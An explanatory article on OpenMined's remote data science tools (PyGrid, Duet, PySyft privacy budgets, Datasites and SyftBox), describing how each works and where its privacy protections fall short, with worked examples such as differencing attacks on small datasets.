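# OpenMined's remote data science infrastructure: PyGrid, Duet and Syft Datasites

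## From a library to servers: remote data science and PyGrid

OpenMined is a non-profit foundation and open-source community that builds software for analysing data without obtaining a copy of it. Its central product is PySyft (Syft for short), a Python library for computing on data held by someone else. From 2020 OpenMined also built systems around the library: PyGrid, a set of servers that host private data and route researchers to it; Duet, a live connection between two notebooks; and Datasites, where researchers submit code for approval. Remote data science is the general practice of sending a computation to where the data is held and receiving only permitted results. The data owner is the person or organisation that holds the data and decides which computations may run and which results may leave. The data scientist is an outsider who wants an answer from data they are not allowed to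 see.

Remote data science responds to what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the copy problem. Anyone who shares information gives up technical control over how it is used. Courts may punish misuse later, but nobody can recall the copy. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Its publishers withdrew it after a controversy over the use of ordinary people's faces without permission, but copies and derived datasets stayed online, and researchers kept publishing papers using the data. Data owners who foresee this have good reason to refuse access, so data that could answer medical or statistical questions goes unused.

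Andrew Trask, a researcher at DeepMind, founded and leads OpenMined, according to GovAI's *Andrew Trask* profile. The PySyft code repository dates from July 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms. OpenMined's *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, an early README, describes a narrow aim of letting non-specialists train neural networks on numbers that stay encrypted throughout. A year later, *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) presented PySyft as a general framework for federated learning, secure multi-party computation and differential privacy. On two small standard datasets, only differential privacy reduced prediction accuracy, though the software as a whole ran much more slowly than ordinary code. By 2021 the community had nearly 12,000 members and a $648,000 grant, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation*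 (2021).

### Three techniques

Federated learning trains a model without gathering the data in one place. OpenMined's *PyGrid*, a written summary of a February 2020 presentation by the PyGrid team's leader, Ionésio Lima Da Costa Junior, gives the example of a company that sends a model to Joe's device. The device trains the model on Joe's data and returns it, and the company sends the updated model to Jane. With many participants, the company can send the model to all of them at once and average the results. The records stay on the devices, but the updates sent to the company contain information about them. OpenMined's *What is Federated Learning?* warned that a server could reconstruct training samples from the updates, even if it followed the protocol faithfully.

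Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with a number that none of them knows. In the 2020 presentation, Andrew splits his private number 5 into 2 and 3, and gives 2 to Marianne and 3 to Bob. Suppose a second person splits 4 into 1 and 3 in the same way. Marianne adds her shares and gets 3, Bob adds his and gets 6, and their results add up to 9, the sum of the two private numbers. Small positive shares reveal a little, since Bob can tell that Andrew's number is probably at least 3. Real systems therefore draw the shares at random from a very large range and let sums wrap around. The developers raised the size of that range to 2^64 in PySyft 0.2.5, according to OpenMined's *Releases*. Multiplication takes more work, and PyGrid used an extra machine to supply the random numbers it requires.

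Differential privacy concerns the published result. It goes back to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so a reader of the result learns almost nothing that depends on a single person's record. With ε = 5, it is about 148, which is weak protection. The epsilons of successive queries add up, so an owner may limit the total, called the privacy budget.

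PySyft's support for the third technique, differential privacy, was less complete than its description suggested. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), which also presented a rival framework from the company Sherpa.ai, reported that PySyft had no differential privacy mechanisms or algorithms at the end of May 2020. This slightly overstates the gap, because OpenMined's release notes for the 0.2 series mention code for PATE, a differentially private way of training models. But owners could not set a privacy budget in PyGrid, and OpenMined still listed one among its goals for 2020.

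### Five properties of an information flow

Trask and colleagues offer a vocabulary for judging such systems. They call a system structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces a chosen rule about who may learn what, when, and for what use. They divide structural transparency into five properties and illustrate each with a posted letter.

- Input privacy means that others can process information without seeing it, as the envelope allows a postal service to do.
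- Output privacy means that a recipient cannot work back from the result to further facts about the inputs. The letter's writer leaves the sensitive details out.
- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a source they trust, as a signature does.
- Output verification lets someone check that the processing was done properly. Here the analogy is a wax seal.
- Flow governance guarantees everyone with a legitimate stake that the agreed use will hold, and settles who may change it. The letter travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

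Keeping the data in place provides part of input privacy, the property under which Trask and colleagues classify federated learning. The data scientist does not receive the records, but the owner may still see the data scientist's model, and the model updates may still reveal records. Output privacy requires another technique, such as differential privacy. Verification also requires something more, because the data scientist cannot see whether the hospital's file is what the hospital describes, or whether the hospital ran the requested code on it. Location alone does not settle governance either, because an access list gives control to the owner but not to patients, who surely have a stake in how others use their records.

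### PyGrid in 2020: the birth records

PyGrid was OpenMined's attempt to turn the library into infrastructure. In the February 2020 version, each data owner controlled a server, called a node, that held the data. A gateway directed researchers to the nodes that held the data they wanted, working like the internet's domain name system. The presentation uses the example of a hospital's paediatric ward that wants to make a month of birth records available.

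The owner connects to the hospital's node, converts the records to tensors (the numerical arrays that machine-learning software uses), and writes a short description of their meaning and structure. The owner then allows three users, Bob, Ana and Alice, to see the real values, attaches one tag for February and another for birth records, and publishes the dataset on the node.

The data scientist does not know which hospital has the data, so they connect to the gateway and search for the tags. The search returns the names of matching nodes, each with pointers to its datasets. A pointer is a local object that stands for a remote one. It passes operations to the remote data without revealing the values, and trying to download them without permission raises an error. To find the average weight, the data scientist asks for the sum of the weight column. The node computes the sum, keeps it, and returns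 only a pointer to it. The data scientist then uses their credentials to retrieve the sum and divides it by five, the number of babies in the example. The same steps give the average height.

OpenMined concluded that the data scientist had learned the averages without receiving private information about any baby. That is a fair conclusion for these two queries if the data scientist has no other information, but the software did not guarantee it. The walkthrough's only access rule is a list of users. It sets no minimum number of rows for a query and no limit on repeated queries, and it leaves unclear whether the person allowed to collect a sum is also one of the three people allowed to read every row.

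Two permitted sums are enough to reveal one baby's weight. If all five weights total 16.5 kg and the first four total 13.2 kg, the fifth baby weighed 3.3 kg. Someone who already knows four of the weights needs only the first sum. *Remote Data Science Part 2*, a later OpenMined introduction, states the general principle as a law: overly accurate answers to too many aggregate questions destroy privacy.

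Differential privacy would address this by adding noise, which distorts the average more when the dataset is small. If the owner caps recorded weights at 6 kg, changing one record can move the total by at most 6 kg. The standard method for ε = 1 then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5 kg to the total. For five babies, that is an error of about 1.7 kg in the average, roughly half the weight of a newborn, while for 5,000 babies it is about 1.7 grams. The walkthrough's dataset was too small for a published average to be both useful and differentially private.

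The birth records are best read as a demonstration of an interface, since OpenMined knew that PyGrid was incomplete. In an early README of OpenMined's *PyGrid* repository, the developers told users not to protect any data with the code because it was "very insecure". OpenMined's 2020 roadmap for PyGrid included automatic tracking of privacy loss and a queue in which owners could evaluate requests, and it described human vetting of results as "likely essential" for early adopters. Human review later became central to Datasites. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes the code requests that Datasites use.

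### PriMIA: a measured experiment

Researchers used PyGrid in medical imaging. In *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (2020), Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues extended PySyft and PyGrid to build a system called PriMIA. The team, mainly from the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London, trained a neural network to classify children's chest X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. A central server sent the network to three computing nodes, and each node trained it on local images. Secure multi-party computation combined the results, and the server sent the combined network out for another round.

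The team tested the federated network on 497 images from routine clinical practice, in sets of 145 and 352. It classified 88% of the smaller set and 89% of the larger correctly. The same network trained on pooled data reached 90% and 91%. The team tested this difference for statistical significance on the smaller set and found it was not significant. Two radiologists each classified 79% of the smaller set correctly, significantly less than the federated network.

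The team also attacked its own models, trying to reconstruct training images from the information exchanged during training. The average reconstruction error was 3.22 for the network with secure aggregation, 2.62 for federated learning without it, and 2.26 for the network trained on pooled data, so secure aggregation made the images harder to recover. However, the spread within each group was wide, and one failed attack sets no limit on what a better one could extract.

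These results support the claim that training across nodes with encrypted aggregation reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. They are weaker evidence about access to private data, because the training images came from a public dataset and no hospital had to open private records to an outsider for training. Kaissis and colleagues published the full study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 24 May 2021, according to Imperial College London's *New AI technology protects privacy in healthcare settings*. The review *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that the system by then included differential privacy, which the 2020 paper does not describe.

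### Changing parts, and two kinds of federated learning

OpenMined renamed and rearranged PyGrid's components several times, which makes the documentation hard to follow across versions, although the division of labour between the components changed less than their names.

| Stage | Routes researchers to data | Holds the data | Also new |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Gateway | Node | |
| Late 2020 | Network | Node | Workers: temporary machines that a node starts to run computations |
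| By 2022 | Network | Domain | HAGrid, a command-line tool for deploying the servers |
| PySyft 0.8.2 | Gateway | Domain server | A one-line launch from a notebook |

The routing server runs outside any owner's institution. According to OpenMined's *Joining a Network*, it offers search, authentication and a private network connection, and holds no data. An owner could also run a domain alone and let researchers connect to it directly.

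PyGrid supported two forms of federated learning, which differ in what the server hosts. In the model-centric form, PyGrid hosts the model, and the data is on phones or in web browsers. A device requests to train, receives the model and a training plan, trains locally, and reports only the difference between the old and new model. PyGrid averages this with reports from perhaps thousands of other devices. In the data-centric form, PyGrid hosts the data. A data scientist finds a dataset and sends a model and a plan as a job request, and the owner's server passes the data, model and plan to a worker. The trained model then goes back to the data scientist. The birth records and most of OpenMined's later work belong to the data-centric form.

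Older documents call the two forms static and dynamic, terms that OpenMined replaced in PySyft 0.2.8. *Remote Data Science Part 2* also uses "data-centric" in an unrelated sense, to mean improving a dataset's quality without changing the code.

The data-centric form was still unfinished in late 2020, according to the README on GitHub's *PyGrid* page. OpenMined was working on the step in which an owner would use a privacy budget to decide whether to approve the release of a trained model. Without that step, a model that has memorised some of the data can leave the server even though the data itself stays there.

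### The rewrite that left PyGrid behind

Late in 2020 OpenMined released PySyft 0.3.0, a complete rewrite of the library. According to the same README, PyGrid still worked only with the 0.2 series, and its developers hoped to support 0.3 by early 2021. Meanwhile, OpenMined told new PySyft users to ignore 0.2, which it would not officially support.

Anyone who wanted to host data for outside researchers that winter therefore had to choose between running PyGrid on a version of the library that OpenMined was leaving behind and using the new library without PyGrid's servers. OpenMined steered newcomers to the new library and to Duet, which didn't require deploying PyGrid.

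The gap closed slowly. Release candidates for PySyft 0.5.0 in spring 2021 added a PyGrid client and then a batch of integration fixes, and OpenMined began moving both projects into one code repository. Hall and colleagues still deferred the parts an institution would need most, including organisational policy controls, dashboards and dataset management, to future work. In November 2021, OpenMined added a notice to its federated learning tutorial saying that the tutorial's version of PySyft was deprecated and that implementations built on it were unlikely to work. A research group that had built on PyGrid in 2020 had to rewrite its code to keep up.

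HAGrid made the next generation of servers easier to install. It launched a domain by default, according to OpenMined's *Deploying your own Domain Server*, but an owner could choose a network instead. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists HAGrid as deprecated.

*Bridging communities* (Ostrowski, Ingerman and Vala, 2022) describes a proof of concept that joined PySyft to TensorFlow Federated, Google's software for federated learning. A data scientist logs in to a domain, obtains references to its datasets and submits a model for training there. The software treats each person's records as a separate participant, even though they are all in one database, so that the algorithms Google uses across phones can also limit what a trained model reveals about any one person. The strength of this protection depends on how much noise is added. In the published example, the data scientist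 sets the noise at one twentieth of the largest contribution a single person can make, which is far too little to hide anyone. The prototype did not yet have the policy engine that would let a data owner require more noise.

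## Duet: live approval between two notebooks, and the attempt to automate it

Duet connects the data owner's Python notebook to the data scientist's without a PyGrid server between them. Emma Bluemke, a doctoral student at Oxford, described it in OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* on 3 November 2020, according to OpenMined's *Emma Bluemke* page. OpenMined wanted a network for studying data at many institutions. Duet was the minimum viable product, because two people had to be able to run one experiment first.

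### One session

The owner launches Duet from their notebook, which prints a long identifier, and gives that identifier to the data scientist by chat or by voice. The data scientist uses it to join, receives a second identifier and sends that back. The connection opens when the owner enters the second identifier. Nobody can join uninvited, but the exchange is only as trustworthy as the chat or call used to share the identifiers.

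In OpenMined's example, the owner creates a tensor of four numbers, [[0, 0], [0, 1]], tags it "data" and makes it searchable. The data scientist lists the available objects and sees the tag and an identifier, but not the numbers. They take a pointer to the tensor and call the sum function on it, as they would on a tensor of their own. The owner's computer adds the numbers and keeps the result, while the data scientist receives only a pointer to it.

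To see the value, the data scientist has to send a request with a name ("sum"), a reason ("To see the result") and a time limit of 30 seconds. Their notebook waits while the owner sees the request in a table. The owner could deny the request but accepts it, and the data scientist's notebook prints 1.

If the data scientist knows that every entry is 0 or 1, they can infer from the sum that exactly one entry is 1, but not which one. They could find out which by selecting the bottom-right entry through the pointer and requesting it under the same name and reason. The two requests would look alike to the owner, whose table shows only the name, reason and identifier of each request. Checking the value before releasing it would not help here, because the sum and the bottom-right entry are both 1.

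### How the connection and the pointers work

Hall and colleagues describe how Duet connects the two notebooks. Most computers sit behind firewalls or routers that block unexpected incoming traffic, so Duet uses a STUN server, as video-calling software does. Each notebook first connects out to this server, which OpenMined runs by default, and this opens a path for replies. The server pairs the two notebooks, which then connect directly through WebRTC, a standard for live communication between two computers.

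After that, all traffic, including the data, pointers, requests and results, travels directly between the notebooks. The server's operator can still learn that two network addresses are connecting, because the server handles the introduction. Users who do not want to rely on OpenMined for this step can run their own copy of the server.

Both notebooks run a node, the part of Syft that receives messages and acts on them, but only the owner's node has an object store, which holds the original data and every intermediate result. Each message carries a digital signature and a key for checking it, and the owner's node verifies the signature before acting. Only the owner's key can approve a request. Because a signature shows which key signed a message but not who holds that key, Hall and colleagues added digital credentials, which let an owner restrict connections to people vouched for by a recognised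 authority.

When the data scientist calls a function on a pointer, their notebook sends a message naming the function. The owner's node looks it up in a tree that mirrors the structure of Python's libraries, and runs it only if it is on an allowlist. The tree also records each function's return type, so the data scientist's notebook can create the next pointer before the owner's computer has finished. The allowlist keeps outsiders from running arbitrary programs on the owner's machine, but they can still combine permitted functions to extract a record, since summing a column and selecting one row are both ordinary operations.

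Error messages can leak data because Python often prints the value that caused the problem, so by default the owner's node replies with an error that reveals nothing. To keep intermediate results from piling up on the owner's machine, the data scientist's notebook tells the store to delete an object when the notebook discards its pointer to it. This remote garbage collection assumes that nobody else is using the object. That is reasonable with two people, but supporting more would need extra bookkeeping.

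### What the owner approves

Each Duet request is for a single value, and even a modest project produces many requests. OpenMined's *Duet Demo*, a summary of a tutorial by Trask, trains a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The data scientist's code goes through the data 14 times in batches of 64 images and requests the training loss, a measure of the model's error, at every tenth batch. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, the code would make 1,316 requests for the loss alone.

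Answering these requests by hand would be impractical, so Duet lets the owner set up handlers that accept or deny them automatically. In the demo, one handler accepts any request named "train_size" and another denies any request named "loss". Training continues, but the data scientist sees a question mark in place of each loss.

Automatic handlers save a trusted colleague's time, but they offer little protection against a dishonest data scientist, because they match requests by name and the data scientist chooses the name. OpenMined warned that the session would fail if the names didn't match, so both sides need "open and honest communication". A more serious risk is that, as the demo describes the handlers, a data scientist could ask for a patient's record under the name "train_size" and receive it without the owner looking.

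The owner's other safeguard was to watch the session. OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving Tech* describes Duet sessions as taking place during a Zoom call, with the data scientist computing "under the watchful eye of the data owner". OpenMined acknowledged that Duet therefore suited only projects short enough for a call, and that people in distant time zones would struggle to schedule one.

OpenGrid was OpenMined's plan to ease this. Its first part was a registry, which OpenMined compared to Craigslist, the classified-ads site. An owner would describe a dataset there without uploading it, and a researcher who found it could arrange a Duet session. OpenMined was already inviting people to register datasets and models in November 2020. It still planned to add an offline mode, in which training and evaluation could run without a call, as well as revenue sharing, reputation scores and billing.

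The registry would help people find each other, and the offline mode would let them work without being online at the same time, but neither would determine which results could be released. If the owner was asleep when a job finished, the result would have to wait unless an automated rule could release it. OpenMined therefore planned to combine "always available" data with automated privacy checks.

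### An encrypted prediction on MNIST

Hall and colleagues used Duet for an experiment in which a data owner wants a prediction about a private image, and a data scientist has a private model that can make one. Neither wants to show the other what they hold. The owner receives the prediction, so they don't need to judge what the data scientist may learn.

The owner could encrypt the image with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on numbers without decrypting them, and send it to the data scientist. That protects both sides, but running a whole network on encrypted numbers is slow, so Hall and colleagues split the network. The owner runs the first layers on the unencrypted image, encrypts the output and sends it. The data scientist runs the remaining layers on the encrypted output and returns an encrypted prediction, which only the owner can decrypt. The experiment compared two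 places to split the network.

| | Earlier split | Later split |
|---|---|---|
| Owner runs, unencrypted | Two convolutional layers | The same, plus a fully connected layer and its activation function |
| Data scientist runs, encrypted | Two fully connected layers with an activation function between them | The last fully connected layer |
| Encrypted signal | 269.86 KB | 139.62 KB |
| Data scientist's computation time | 4.17 s | 97 ms |

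The later split made the data scientist's part 43 times faster and the signal about half the size. The gain comes from giving the owner more of the model, not from better encryption. Each successive multiplication on encrypted numbers uses up part of a large number called the modulus, so longer encrypted computations need a larger modulus. A larger modulus makes the encrypted data bigger and the arithmetic slower. The later split needed a modulus of 88 bits, compared with 140 bits for the earlier one. But with the later split, the data scientist keeps only the final layer secret, and Hall and colleagues warn that sharing too many layers exposes the model to theft.

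Even the smaller signal was about 40 times the size of the original 3.47 KB image. The timings come from one laptop processor, and the smaller ones look unreliable because the owner's unencrypted part took 27 ms with the earlier split and 1 ms with the later one, even though the later one involved more work. An error of that size cannot account for a gap of four seconds. Hall and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were. The experiment measures the time and data needed for one encrypted flow, but does not show whether an owner using Duet can tell a safe request from an unsafe one.

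### Replacing case-by-case approval with a budget

In *Towards General-purpose Infrastructure for Protecting Scientific Data Under Study*, Trask and Prakash (2021) proposed removing the data owner from individual decisions. They argued that, to be safe, an owner must read the code of every experiment, which takes time and expertise that many owners lack. If the computation is encrypted, the owner must also be an expert in encrypted computation. Under their proposal, the owner sets a privacy budget once. The data scientist can then run any analysis and download any result until the budget runs out, after which the software refuses further requests.

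Enforcing such a budget requires knowing how much each person's data can affect each result, because this determines how much noise to add. An expert can work this out in advance for a fixed set of queries, but when data scientists write their own code in a notebook, the software has to work it out as the computation proceeds.

Trask and Prakash's answer is a data structure called PrivateScalar. It represents a number as a polynomial with one variable for each person, along with a public minimum and maximum for each variable. If 100 people contribute their ages, the first person's age starts as the polynomial x₁, the second's as x₂, and so on. When the data scientist takes the mean, the software builds the polynomial (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/100, which records how each person's age enters the result. The software calculates the value only when the result is published, and adds noise to it then.

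It then charges each person separately. The method comes from earlier work by Feldman and Zrnic and uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant in which losses are easier to add up over many queries. Person i's loss is

α · Lᵢ² · xᵢ² / (2σ²),

where xᵢ is the person's value, Lᵢ is the most that the result can change per unit of change in that value, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and α is a parameter of the variant. For the mean of 100 ages, Lᵢ is 1/100. With noise of one year, an 80-year-old loses 0.32α and a 20-year-old 0.02α. The older person affects the mean four times as much, and so uses up their budget 16 times as fast.

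Multiplying two people's values is harder. In x₁ · x₂, the first person's effect depends on the second person's private value, so a privacy budget deduction based on that effect could itself leak information. The software uses the public maximum for the second person's value instead. If nobody can be older than 120, then L₁ is 120, whatever the second person's real age. Trask and Prakash knew of no earlier tool that could bound such products.

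The proposal tracks individuals as well as datasets because the same person can appear in more than one dataset. Suppose Bob studies one hospital's records and Alice another's, each with a budget of ε = 3. If some patients attended both hospitals, Bob and Alice could pool their results and learn more about those patients than either budget allows. The limit should therefore apply to each patient, wherever their data is held. The proposal also lets data scientists practise with a simulated copy of the budget to see whether a result would be accurate enough to justify the budget it would use.

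Trask and Prakash note that PrivateScalar handles only polynomials, which excludes thresholds, so it could not count the people over 65. They also note that when a computation mixes many people's values and some may be negative, the polynomial can grow very large and the bounds can take a lot of computation. They left side-channel attacks, which extract information from things like running time, to future work. They built a prototype on an early version of PySyft 0.3.0. In the introduction they say they will measure its performance, but the paper contains no measurements. The design has a sound basis in privacy theory, but the paper gives little evidence that it was practical.

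### Budgets in PySyft 0.6 and 0.7

Automatic budgets reached users in PySyft 0.6, the release series that also made the Duet tutorials obsolete. On 18 November 2021, OpenMined added a deprecation notice to *Duet Demo* telling readers to wait for 0.6.0. The same notice appears on its federated learning tutorial and on *Introducing PySyft TensorFlow*, an older post about a different feature, so OpenMined was retiring old versions of the library rather than singling out Duet.

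*Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*, by Kyoko Eng, who became product lead for PyGrid in 2021, explains how budgets worked in version 0.6. The owner set a limit for each data scientist. To publish a result, the data scientist chose the amount of noise and received the answer immediately, without the owner's approval. If a query went over the limit, the software removed some people's data from the calculation.

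Removing people protects them but can distort the result. Under Trask and Prakash's formula, the oldest people in a study of ages would reach their limits first, and the mean would drop. In a mock-up in Eng's *Prototyping a Differential Privacy Dashboard*, the mean age falls from a true value of 39.5 to 38.4 after the removals. Limits for each data scientist also do not stop Bob and Alice from pooling their results. The dashboard, which Eng's team designed for PySyft 0.7, added a chart of the total exposure across all data scientists on a node and an optional cap. These would not cover a patient whose records are also at another hospital.

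Eng's team tested the 0.6 features in November 2021 with people who all had data science experience but rated their knowledge of privacy at 2 out of 5 on average. The participants learned to call the functions, but they had trouble with the information that differential privacy needs about a dataset, and more trouble choosing a budget. The word "budget" misled them into expecting that they could top it up, but nobody can take back what a result has revealed. Eng does not report the number of participants, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of difficulty than of how common they were. The study also exposed a flaw in the design of 0.6, in which data scientists were expected to request an epsilon for data they could not see. Eng concluded that owners should set the limits, since only they know the whole dataset.

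PySyft 0.7 replaced the engine. According to OpenMined's release notes, the old engine tracked single numbers, while the new one worked on whole tensors, at a scale of a billion rows, and used automatic differentiation to calculate each person's influence. This addressed the performance problem that Trask and Prakash had foreseen. In the same notes, OpenMined warned that Syft was not ready for pilots on private data without the organization's help.

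The owner still had to supply a lot of information. In OpenMined's *Announcing Proof-of-Concept Support for TFF in PySyft 0.7*, a tutorial with medical images, the owner declares that pixel values run from 0 to 255, links every image to a patient, and gives the data scientist a privacy budget (epsilon) of 9,999. An epsilon that large gives no meaningful privacy protection, so it must have been chosen to keep the demonstration running.

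For model training through Google's TensorFlow Federated, the developers had not yet settled who should check that a computation is acceptable, according to TensorFlow's *Notes from the SIG Federated meeting on 10/13/2022* (2022). They were considering options ranging from manual approval by the owner to automatic rules that would cap epsilon and scan the model's code for attempts to reach the file system.

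OpenMined then rebuilt PySyft around code that data scientists submit for review. The 0.8.0 release notes deprecate 0.7 and list no budget engine among the new features. A later OpenMined guide, *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft*, confirms that PySyft has no built-in differential privacy. Data scientists can call an outside library such as OpenDP in the code they submit, but they and the owner must track the budget themselves. OpenMined's FAQ still presents differential privacy as one of the technologies that let owners approve some requests automatically, but only the 0.6 and 0.7 series had software that enforced a budget without the owner's involvement.

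## Datasites: submitted code, mock data and the owner's approval

Since PySyft 0.8, the data scientist has submitted a whole function as a code request, which the owner can read before it runs on private data. Earlier, a Duet request covered a single value and showed the owner a name and a reason, but not the calculation that produced the value. OpenMined reports in the 0.8 release notes that it also rebuilt its servers from scratch and added projects, a new request system and objects that pair mock data with real data.

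The README *Perform data science on data* still calls the server a domain in version 0.8.6. OpenMined renamed it a Datasite in version 0.9. OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* compares a Datasite to a website where visitors download the answer to a question instead of the files.

### One study, from upload to release

OpenMined's tutorial for version 0.9 follows Owen, who manages a cancer research laboratory, and Rachel, an outside data scientist. Owen has a table of tumour measurements and a table of diagnoses. In *Part 1*, Owen turns each table into an asset containing the real data and a mock version with the same structure but artificial values, then uploads both assets and creates an account for Rachel.

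OpenMined's *Part 3* follows Rachel, who can open the mock tables but has no permission to read the real ones. She writes a function that splits the patients into training and test groups, trains a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis, and returns its accuracy on each group. Once the function works on the mock data, she binds it to the two named assets and submits it in a project with a short description of the study's purpose. The request is then pending, and PySyft returns an error if she tries to run the function before it is approved.

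In OpenMined's *Part 4*, Owen reads the code and runs it on the mock data, then on the real data. Both times, PySyft warns that the code came from a user and "could be UNSAFE". The classifier's accuracy on the mock data is 67% for the training set and 59% for the test set, compared with 99% and 97% on the real data. Owen approves the request, and Rachel collects the result in *Part 5*.

OpenMined tells owners to check the code against the project description. Rachel's description includes a step that converts the labels with LabelEncoder, but her function omits it, and Owen approves the code anyway. The mismatch is harmless, but it passed review in a 14-statement teaching example written by the people who built the review process.

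Owen also sees the result before approving, which PySyft does not require. In OpenMined's *Jobs API (.jobs)*, the owner approves the code first. The data scientist then starts the private run as a job, a task queued on the server, and fetches the result when it finishes, without anyone checking it first. An owner who wants to inspect the output has to run the function before approving it, as Owen did.

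OpenMined's *PySyft* tutorial describes a public demo server where anyone can try a shorter version of the study. A guest requests the average radius of cell nuclei in benign and malignant tumours and gets the answer within seconds, because the server approves every request automatically. OpenMined acknowledges that this puts no limit on what a guest can ask. The demo shows how submission works but doesn't test the owner's approval.

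### What the software enforces after approval

OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two kinds of rule to stop a data scientist from running an approved function on other data or running it repeatedly. An input policy fixes which assets the function may use. An output policy controls what it may release over successive runs, and the standard one allows a single run. Rachel's request used both. The data scientist writes the policies into the request, so the owner has to review them along with the function.

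Data owners can also ask for custom policies. OpenMined's example allows ten runs and returns only the parts of the output named in advance. Rules that release only aggregates, or that enforce a privacy budget, would protect patients better. PySyft does not include such rules, and OpenMined invites the community to contribute them.

A limit on the number of runs does not restrict what the code outputs. In OpenMined's demonstration of its ten-run policy, the owner approves a function that returns its input unchanged. OpenMined's *Syncing API (.sync)* illustrates malicious code with a function that has the same body.

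### The air-gapped arrangement

That guide explains how to keep the private data on a server with no outside connection. The owner runs two servers, called the low side and the high side. The low side holds mock data and accepts outside users, who write and test their code there. The high side holds the private data, and only the owner can reach it. The owner reviews a request on the low side, transfers it to the high side, runs the code there and brings the result back to the low side.

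PySyft compares the two servers and lists the differences, so the owner can choose what to transfer. Results and logs have separate checkboxes, because a function can print private values into its log. Sharing a result also approves the request, so the owner approves a specific result as well as the code. OpenMined labels the transfer feature beta.

The gap in this arrangement keeps outsiders away from the private server, but the owner still carries answers across it, and a few ordinary answers can be enough to expose a patient. OpenMined's *Datasite Server* therefore understates the risks when it lists them as "None".

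### Two harmless averages

Suppose a Datasite holds the ages of ten patients. A data scientist requests the mean, and the owner approves the code and releases the answer, 52. A later request is for the mean age of patients diagnosed since 2015. This group excludes one of the ten, and its mean age is 50.

The ten ages add up to 10 × 52 = 520, and the nine ages add up to 9 × 50 = 450, so the tenth patient is 70. Anyone who knows which patient had the earlier diagnosis then knows that patient's age. This is a differencing attack, and it needs no malicious code. The same subtraction could expose a baby's weight in PyGrid's birth records.

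PySyft's standard policies would allow both requests, because each function uses a permitted asset and runs once. The run limit applies to each submitted function separately, so running the first doesn't count towards the second's limit. Inspecting the output would not help, since neither 52 nor 50 looks sensitive. Even a rule that every average must cover at least five patients would allow both requests.

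To notice the problem, the owner needs a history of which patients contributed to each released result. A record of the code alone is not enough, because running the same function before and after someone joins the dataset could expose them. The history also has to cover every data scientist, because two of them could request one mean each and compare the results. A Datasite lists past requests, but OpenMined does not describe any tool that compares which patients' data they used, and with dozens of releases nobody could check every combination by hand.

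Differential privacy addresses the problem without searching past queries. Suppose the owner caps ages at 100 and spends ε = 1 on each answer. The standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 years to the mean of the ten patients. Someone who subtracts the two totals gets the tenth patient's age with a typical error of 200 years. As with the birth records, though, the noise also makes the mean of so few patients useless to an honest researcher. PySyft 0.9 relies on an outside library to add the noise.

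An owner who inspects only the output can also miss data that was deliberately hidden in it. Rachel's function returned its training accuracy as 0.9859154929577465, which is 420 correct answers out of 426, but two or three digits would have been enough for her purpose. A dishonest function could encode a patient's age in the remaining digits, and the number would look just as ordinary. Rounding the output removes most of the room for hidden data. Without rounding, the owner has to find the code that hides it.

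### Mock data can leak, and it can mislead

The risk of sharing mock data depends on how the owner makes it, although OpenMined tells data owners that it poses no risk to them. A table of random numbers the same size as the real one reveals the column names and perhaps the number of patients, which will usually be acceptable. An owner who wants more realistic mock data might shuffle each column of the real table, but every value would still be real, including the age of a 104-year-old patient.

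Owners can also expose private data by mistake. OpenMined's *Datasets & Assets (.datasets)* warns them not to supply private data as the mock. The set-up code in OpenMined's air-gap guide puts three toy numbers marked "real data" on the low-side server, which is supposed to hold only mock data.

Safer mock data is often less useful. The 59% accuracy on Rachel's mock test group gave no indication of the 97% she would get on real patients, so she could not have used it to choose between two classifiers. Code that works on the mock data can also crash on the real data if the columns or values differ, or take much longer because the real dataset is larger. The data scientist cannot read the log of a private run straight away, according to OpenMined's guide to jobs, and may need the owner's help to find the fault.

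A clean run on mock data is also weak evidence that a function is safe. The data scientist has a copy of the mock data, so a malicious function could be written to detect it and do harm only when run on the real data.

### What review demands of the owner

OpenMined promises on its *PySyft* product page that, at the highest security setting, no research code runs on private data without employees "observing every line". Rachel's function is short, but it calls scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library whose code Owen does not read. A reviewer has to understand Python, recognise attempts to attack the server, and judge what a result reveals about patients when combined with earlier results, but a laboratory manager may have none of these skills.

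OpenMined acknowledges that researchers have to wait for reviews and that owners have to spend time on them, without saying how long either takes.

Review is still useful because it stops a function that simply returns the table, and it leaves a record of who asked for what. It probably works best for a few known researchers who have reputations to lose and ask few questions. It gives much weaker protection against a stranger who can submit many requests, especially if the owner judges each one separately.

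### SyftBox: synchronised files

A Datasite in PySyft 0.9 is a server that outsiders can reach, or two servers with a manual procedure for moving work between them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists practical problems that academic work on privacy had largely overlooked, including how to avoid opening new holes in a firewall and how to use channels that organisations already trust. OpenMined's newer systems exchange files instead of having data scientists connect to the owner's server.

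SyftBox synchronises selected files between participants. OpenMined's *SyftBox Protocol* redefines a datasite as an identity on the network, typically an email address, whose owner runs a SyftBox client. Permission files determine who can read or change each file. SyftBox synchronises the public folder that holds mock data, but never the separate folder that holds private data.

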